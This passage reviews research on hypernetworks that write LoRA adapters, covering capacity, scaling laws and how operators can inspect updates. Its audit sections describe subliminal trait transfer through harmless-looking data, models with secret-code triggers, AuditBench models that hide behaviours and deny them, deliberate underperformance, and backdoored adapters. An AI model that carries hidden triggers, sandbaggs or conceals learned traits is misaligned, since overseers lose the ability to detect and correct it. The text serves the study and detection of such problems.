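A better choice of training text more than doubled Llama's score. Data written by GPT-4.1 gave better results than data written by Llama-3.1-8B. An adapter that could store the material did not learn it well from the original text alone.

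### How much can a LoRA adapter store?

Back and colleagues measured storage with two datasets. PhoneBook lists invented names and phone numbers, and the model has to return each number exactly. CounterFact contains false statements that contradict what the model has already learned. They trained adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from each dataset.

The amount of text an adapter could store was limited, much as it is for a fast weight matrix, and the limit rose with rank. Back and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the most text an adapter could hold with acceptable accuracy by its number of parameters. Low ranks were the most efficient, so doubling the rank eventually gives much less than double the storage.

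The adapters probably had enough parameters to store the entries. If a PhoneBook entry takes 20 tokens and has ten random digits, 20,000 tokens contain about 33,000 bits to memorise. A rank-8 adapter with 3.4 million parameters would need to hold only about a hundredth of a bit in each. The limit probably depends on the training recipe and on interference between entries, and Back and colleagues state it only for a fixed training set-up.

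Another of their experiments supports this. It compared one large adapter trained on 64,000 tokens of PhoneBook with several small adapters that split the same data and had the same total number of parameters. The large adapter had reached its capacity, while the small ones stayed accurate as long as the right one was always loaded. Choosing the right one is hard in practice. On the machine-learning papers, choosing an adapter by comparing text embeddings could do worse than keeping all the papers in one adapter.

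Across Qwen3 models, scores rose clearly as the target model grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights and from 8 to 14 billion, but hardly at all from 1.7 to 8 billion. Raising the rank of Doc-to-LoRA's generated adapters from 8 to 16 helped on only two of three benchmarks.

### Scaling laws for hypernetworks

A scaling law describes how a model's loss changes with size. Dhankhar and colleagues fitted laws of the form

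loss = a · xᵇ

where x is a size and b is negative. Their hypernetworks had between 167 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The training set had 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some need one fact and others a chain of up to four, such as the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country. Three subjects (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering) were kept out of training to serve as unfamiliar domains.

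The table converts the exponents into the percentage by which each doubling lowers the loss.

| What doubles | Familiar domains | Unfamiliar domains | Unfamiliar, reworded | Unfamiliar, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | 6.4 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Hypernetwork depth | 5.9 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Target model, with a hypernetwork | 14.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| Target model, with LoRA fine-tuning | 15.9 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
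| Target model, with full fine-tuning | 15.9 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 6.8 |

As model size increases, fine-tuning improves slightly faster on familiar domains, while the hypernetwork improves faster on unfamiliar ones. The hypernetwork's faster rate relative to full fine-tuning disappears when the questions keep their original wording. Each rate is fitted to four to six model sizes, and a faster rate doesn't by itself mean a lower loss.

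Enlarging the target model lowers the loss more than enlarging the hypernetwork does, but the comparison is imperfect because a larger target model has larger matrices, which make the hypernetwork larger too. As the target model grew from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the hypernetwork grew from 310 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the loss fell by about 53%. At the rate found for widening the hypernetwork, its growth alone would lower the loss by about 19%, so the larger target model still seems to account for most of the fall.

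Dhankhar and colleagues advise spending a limited compute budget on the target model first. Their results suggest that hypernetwork depth is an exception, since going from one layer to 16 lowers the loss by about 22% and adds only 1.4% to the compute. Widening the hypernetwork 16-fold lowers the loss by about 23% but takes seven times the compute.

The hypernetwork averages everything it has processed into a single vector and generates more than two million adapter numbers from it. The vector has between 64 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the hypernetwork's width, so a wider hypernetwork can produce a larger family of adapters. Adding depth helps about as much as adding width, even though it doesn't change the vector's size, so much of the improvement must come from making better use of the same number of dimensions.

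### What did that hypernetwork know at test time?

Dhankhar and colleagues give two conflicting descriptions of the test. In their abstract and introduction, the hypernetwork produces one fixed adapter, and the model then answers without access to the facts. In their method section, it produces an adapter from a small set of facts, usually four, with one relevant to the question and the rest random. They don't say which setup they used in the evaluation.

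No fact used in the test questions appears in the training data, so a fixed adapter can't have stored those facts. With a fixed adapter, the test would mostly measure how well training draws out knowledge already stored in the target model. If the hypernetwork instead received the relevant fact, the fine-tuned models were at a disadvantage because they had to answer using only what was stored in their weights.

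The losses are weak evidence for the fixed-adapter explanation. For a target model with 1.5 billion weights, the fitted curves give a loss on familiar domains of about 0.61 with the hypernetwork and 0.56 with LoRA fine-tuning. Some of the questions need only one fact, so a hypernetwork that had just received that fact should have had a loss below 0.61. But averaging all the facts into one vector might have lost the name that the question asks for, which would also explain the higher loss.

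The unfamiliar domains were unfamiliar only to the hypernetwork, since the target model already answered questions about them more accurately than average. The hypernetwork may have improved faster there because it disturbs existing knowledge less than fine-tuning does, which would be useful but is different from adding knowledge. That would also explain why a higher rank helped LoRA fine-tuning so little in this study, as extra storage can't help with facts that were never in the training data. On the fitted curve, the loss fell only from 0.59 at rank 2 to 0.54 at rank 64.

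### Can a generator teach a new skill?

Generators can clearly supply missing information, as CLIK's adapters did for passages about fictional people and places.

The evidence mostly suggests that these methods bring out skills the model already has. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the expert vectors in Transformer² depend on components already in the model. In the Text-to-LoRA results in *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a single adapter shared by all tasks provides most of the gain, which would be hard to explain if each task description taught a separate skill. The agents that improved with vSFT could already solve over half of the household tasks.

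A generator can probably pass on a new skill that was included in its meta-training. Charakorn and colleagues report that Text-to-LoRA can compress hundreds of trained adapters. If gradient descent had put a new skill into one of those adapters, Text-to-LoRA could presumably write it into a fresh copy of the model. The skill would come from that adapter's training data, and the text description would only select it.

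If the skill is missing from the meta-training too, the input has to provide it. A request to translate from Kalamang contains no Kalamang words or grammar, so no generator could produce the right adapter from that request, however many weight changes it can express. A textbook does contain them, but the successful attempt to store the Kalamang textbook in a model's weights used hours of gradient descent.

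The strongest apparent counterexample is a text-only model that classified photographs through generated weights, a result Sakana AI highlights. Every new photograph needs a new adapter, made with the help of a vision model, so the text-only model did not learn to process images itself.

For data-mediated updates, SEAL's puzzle experiment comes closer to showing a new ability, because the model solved none of the test puzzles before it updated itself. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the ability was absent.

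A better test would use an invented language or set of rules on which the target model does no better than chance, with nothing similar in the meta-training. The generator would receive the rules, and the adapted model would have to apply them to new cases. SHINE failed to link facts in an adapter to facts the model already knew, which is discouraging because applying a rule to a new case requires a similar kind of link.

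## Can people check what an update will do?

People can check an update by reading the text it was made from, examining its numbers, or testing the model after applying it. None of these is enough alone. Training data can look harmless and still pass on an unwanted trait, and the best attempt so far at recovering new facts from weights misses nearly all of them. The papers on reading weights report no tests on updates that a hypernetwork wrote.

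### What there is to inspect

SEAL leaves the most text to read. Its self-edit and the source passage are the whole training set, so a reviewer can see every example before gradient descent starts. The other designs leave less:

| Design | Text a person can read | What the system writes | Can an operator test the update before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | The full training set | An adapter | Yes |
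| Doc-to-LoRA | The document | An adapter | Yes |
| Text-to-LoRA | A description of the task | An adapter | Yes |
| vSFT | Instructions, examples and feedback | An adapter for each attempt | Only by pausing between attempts |
| Transformer², choosing by category | The name of a category | One of a few stored vectors | Yes, all of them in advance |
| DeltaNet and similar layers | Only the conversation itself | A matrix that changes at every token | No |

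Nothing in a conversation shows what a delta-rule layer has stored. Transformer² is unusual because an operator can try every possible outcome before release. Nobody can tell what a multiplier does by looking at it, but with three expert vectors there are only four outcomes to test. An adapter's numbers are always available, but a person can't learn anything by reading 3.4 million of them.

### Training data that look harmless

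A readable training set seems to make an update safe to approve. If every example is true and inoffensive, the update ought to be harmless too. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is a counterexample. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A teacher model gets a system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation, telling it that it loves cats.
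2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks up the preference for cats, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" But someone who read all 10,000 lists in one of Nief and colleagues' training sets would find only numbers.

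The effect depends heavily on the LoRA rank and even more on the system prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. After training at rank 8 with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt.

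Nief and colleagues found no effect after full fine-tuning, but their conclusion that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA seems too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Even if the effect were limited to LoRA, it would still be a concern for SEAL, whose main experiments use LoRA.

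Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found weak transfer. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and their training data came in a different order, 19% of students did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

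Checking examples one at a time may not work in some cases. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's lists began with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia models, the random lists kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer. Slight changes in how often each number appeared carried most of the preference, so no single list contained anything objectionable. In four models from OLMo, another open family, the random lists kept only 5% to 36%.

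Self-edits are prose rather than numbers, but training on prose can also pass on a trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tests paraphrases from a biased model, with strict checks that each one kept the original meaning. Training on them raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points when the texts were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further kinds of task, even after GPT-4.1 had screened the data for references to the trait. In summarisation, transfer was almost complete for whales but absent for giraffes. The paper also presents a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without hurting task performance.

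In SEAL, the same model writes the self-edit and trains on it, so the writer and the learner have identical weights. A model can't pass itself a trait it already has, so the danger is in traits it has only temporarily because of its prompt, like the preference of the teacher in the cat experiment. If a web page with a hidden instruction biased a model for one session, a self-edit from that session might make the bias permanent, even if every sentence in the self-edit was true. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested SEAL. Most of the evidence also concerns animal preferences, although Cloud and colleagues passed on harmful behaviour as well.

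Knowing the teacher's instruction doesn't always help predict the result. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher told to love cats and 8% for the original model. The instruction mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher was told to love it and 3% if it was told to hate it.

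Reading a self-edit is still useful for finding false claims, bad advice and planted instructions, but it can't rule out other changes.

### Is a hypernetwork's input text as good?

A supporter of direct weight writing could reply that people can also read a hypernetwork's input, which is usually shorter than a training set. This is fair when they are checking a document's content. For example, a person can find a wrong price as easily in a price list given to Doc-to-LoRA as in a self-edit.

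Reading the text an adapter was made from tells people less about the adapter's other effects. A training example contains the answer that gradient descent will make more likely, but a task description contains no answers. The adapter Text-to-LoRA writes for a description depends on the 479 tasks in its meta-training, and it produced usable adapters even from random descriptions. With Doc-to-LoRA, the sentence "You are a useful assistant" halved the model's score on unrelated questions, which nobody would have predicted from reading it. A full review would also have to cover the meta-training data, which can run to 3.2 million texts, too many for people to read.

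Unless it samples at random, a fixed hypernetwork writes practically the same adapter every time it gets the same text, so an auditor can run it again to confirm that an adapter came from the text on record. Its faults also tend to recur, which makes them easier to find. Charakorn and colleagues needed only two irrelevant texts to find a problem that probably affects most of Doc-to-LoRA's adapters. Each self-edit, by contrast, starts a new training run that can fail in a different way.

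Whether subliminal signals can pass through a hypernetwork is an open question. The studies above all used gradient descent on the teacher's data.

### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

Many different adapter files can contain the same update, since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix R. This ambiguity makes adapters hard for a program to read, as well as hard for a hypernetwork to copy. At rank 1, R is a nonzero number. For example, if B is the column (3, 1) and A is the row (1, 0), their product is [3 0; 1 0]. With R = 2, the file contains (6, 2) and (0.5, 0) instead, but the product is the same. At higher ranks, R can also mix the rows of A, so a single row has no fixed meaning. A classifier trained on the raw entries may therefore learn how the file stores an update instead of what the update does.

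Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before any learning starts. They first write each thin matrix as a product of perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small triangular matrix, a standard step known as QR decomposition:

B = Q_B T_B and Aᵀ = Q_A T_A, so BA = Q_B (T_B T_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. Its singular value decomposition, multiplied by Q_B on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right, gives the decomposition of the whole update:

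ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

These components depend only on ΔW, so every pair B and A with the same product gives the same list, apart from the signs and cases where two singular values are equal. A convention fixes the signs. The shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing ΔW directly. A transformer then takes the components from all layers and predicts a property of the adapter.

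W2T is good at predicting how well an adapter works. For adapters trained on ARC-Easy, its estimates of their accuracy were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.77 for the best program using raw entries. It is much worse at telling what was in the training text. Han and colleagues trained adapters on comments that expressed particular emotions and used W2T to identify which ones. It scored 61% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, but it scored 90% at identifying which facial features were in the photographs used to train adapters for an image generator. All these tests use a fixed list of possible answers, so W2T can't detect a change that nobody thought to list.

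Amjith and colleagues use a simpler method, the weight lens, which needs no training. For each word w, they find the direction τ that distinguishes the word in the original model's activations, and then measure how strongly the update writes along it:

s(w) = the sum over matrices of ‖τᵀΔW‖².

They applied the method to 30 students that had picked up a preference from training on numbers. When it ranked 12,688 English words for each student, the student's own trait came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the students that preferred cats, the top word was "kitten". The method therefore found preferences in the weights that were invisible in the training data. Some word always ranks first, even for an adapter with no trait, so the method needs ordinary adapters for comparison. The traits were also single concepts with obvious names, and a tendency to flatter the user might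 be harder to find this way.

### Training a model to describe an update

A plain-language description of an update would be more useful to a reviewer than a score. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a model to describe its own weight change. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each with a known change, then trained one extra LoRA adapter that works with all of them. When the adapter is active, the changed model should correctly answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?"

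In the main test, each copy had a favourite topic that it brought up only if the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. One copy talked about American basketball, for example. Goel and colleagues trained their method on 4,660 such copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model marked the answers from 1 to 5. The method averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B, while questioning the model without the code scored 1.21 with one direct question and 1.38 with twenty ordinary ones. In a second test, each copy had trained on 100 stories that all expanded one news headline, and the method averaged 4.22 at recovering the headline.

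But an adapter trained on topics scored only 1.25 on headlines, and one trained on headlines scored 1.22 on topics. Both scores are close to the lowest possible. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it failed in all 100 cases on each of five models. A reviewer could therefore learn that a model has a hidden behavior without learning what triggers it.

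Larger models and more varied training helped. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on up to eight kinds of behaviour, mostly with a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They tested the resulting tool on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each hide a worrying behaviour and have learned not to admit it. An AI investigator using the tool identified the behaviour in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, although the investigator was allowed ten guesses. False alarms remain a problem. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the tool's answers mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its answers on similar models that don't underperform deliberately.

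*Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) attempts a harder version of the task. It trains a complete copy of Qwen3-14B to describe any update added to its weights. The question gives no hint about what the update contains, which may be a new fact or a new habit. In a quarter of the training examples, the update is zero or random noise, and the model has to answer that it finds nothing. This should discourage it from inventing a description, which Chen and colleagues say earlier methods do readily.

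Given 100 tries at each update it hadn't trained on, the Reader produced at least one correct description for 16% of habits and 2% of facts. An operator wouldn't know which of the 100 answers to believe, so the practical success rate is lower. Chen and colleagues had checked that the original model could answer questions about each fact only after the update, so the facts the Reader missed were in the weights.

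The Reader may be more useful for checking a specific suspicion. It assigned the correct description about 13% more probability per token with the matching update in place than with a different update of the same kind. A 20-token description would therefore be about 12 times as likely with the matching update. An operator could in principle score a list of feared changes, such as "refuses fewer harmful requests", instead of relying on the Reader to generate them unprompted. Chen and colleagues used this signal to edit models but did not test it as a way to check updates.

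### Would this work on generated adapters?

The papers on W2T, the weight lens, Diff Interpretation Tuning, Introspection Adapters and the Imprint Reader report results only for updates from gradient descent. So does *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026), which presents a detector for adapters that someone has tampered with. The detector separated tampered from clean adapters without error in three model families, but the paper assumes an attacker who doesn't try to evade detection.

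The algebra in W2T holds for any product BA, however it was produced. But a program that learned from trained adapters may not work on generated ones, because generated adapters occupy a distinct region of weight space and share a large common part. A tampering detector could flag all of them or none. The weight lens might rank the same few words first for every document unless an operator subtracts the average adapter beforehand. The lens also works only on matrices that write directly into the activations passed from layer to layer. Doc-to-LoRA changes a matrix of this kind, but Text-to-LoRA changes the query and value matrices, so the lens formula doesn't apply to it without modification.

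Generated adapters should be easier to study in one respect, because it takes less time to produce a large training set of them. Goel and colleagues ran gradient descent 8,760 times to build their training set of headline updates. At 0.09 seconds each, Doc-to-LoRA could write that many adapters in about 13 minutes, each with its source text as a label. But a model trained on these pairs to interpret adapters would mostly learn to recover the text, which the operator already has. To find side effects, it would need labels that describe how each adapted model behaves, and someone would have to test the models to get them.

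### Adapters from written safety policies

*Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) generates adapters from safety policies, which people write specifically to control a model's behaviour. The policies cover subjects such as privacy, misinformation and violence. A frozen model turns each policy into a list of numbers, an attention layer combines the lists, and a small network outputs one LoRA adapter that every layer of the target model shares. An operator can switch a policy off by hiding it from the attention layer.

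For training data, the target model answered harmful requests with different policies in its prompt. The hypernetwork then learned to produce the same answers without the policies there, and to prefer the answer that fits the policies currently switched on. These are the shares of safe responses with all policies on:

| Method | 1.5-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.8% | 80.0% |
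| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning about the policies | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% |

The generated adapter does at least as well as the alternatives. On the larger model, it also reduces the average number of tokens to 577, from 2,082 when the policies are in the prompt.

Switching policies off is less precise. Pathmanathan and Huang switched off two policies at a time and had a language model count how often the target model's reasoning still mentioned each subject. The table shows the change for the 7-billion-weight model:

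| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and privacy | −77% | −52% | +3% |
| Misinformation and sexual content | −71% | +6% | −36% |
| Privacy and sexual content | +34% | −54% | −31% |

In the last row, mentions of misinformation rose by a third although that policy stayed on. Putting the policies in the prompt had a side effect of similar size in the same test, reducing mentions of misinformation by 36%. The model still mentioned subjects whose policies were off in its reasoning, and it often stayed safe on subjects such as violence because its original training already covered them. Anyone can read these policies and see which ones are on, but Pathmanathan and Huang had to run the model to find out what turning them on or off does.

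The number of possible adapters is small, though, if the policies are fixed. Eight policies allow 256 combinations, and an operator could test each one before offering it to anyone. An operator can't test every possible adapter if the system accepts any document.

### What a practical check would need

A useful log would record the input text, the hypernetwork's version and the adapter's strength. If a model wrote the text, the log should also include that model's name and the prompt it was given, because with subliminal learning the effect of a text depends as much on which model wrote it as on what it says. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* likewise suggests tracking where data come from and testing the model that produced them.

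The update also has to be reversible. If the operator stores B and A separately from W, they can easily undo the update by removing B and A. This is harder when updates accumulate in the same weights, as in the shared adapter of *Parametric Skills*, which changes a little after every accepted solution. The operator would need to save a copy of the adapter before each change.

Tests run before an update is used should cover its intended purpose, unrelated questions, and requests the model should refuse. They should also use the system prompts the model will have when deployed, because the student model that mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under one prompt would have passed a test under another.

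Testing takes away much of the speed advantage. Running 200 test questions at half a second each takes 100 seconds, about a thousand times as long as Doc-to-LoRA takes to write an adapter for a short passage. That delay is acceptable for a manual that people will consult for months, but not for a system that writes a new adapter for every question. The operator of such a system can only test the hypernetwork on a large sample of inputs beforehand and monitor the answers afterwards.
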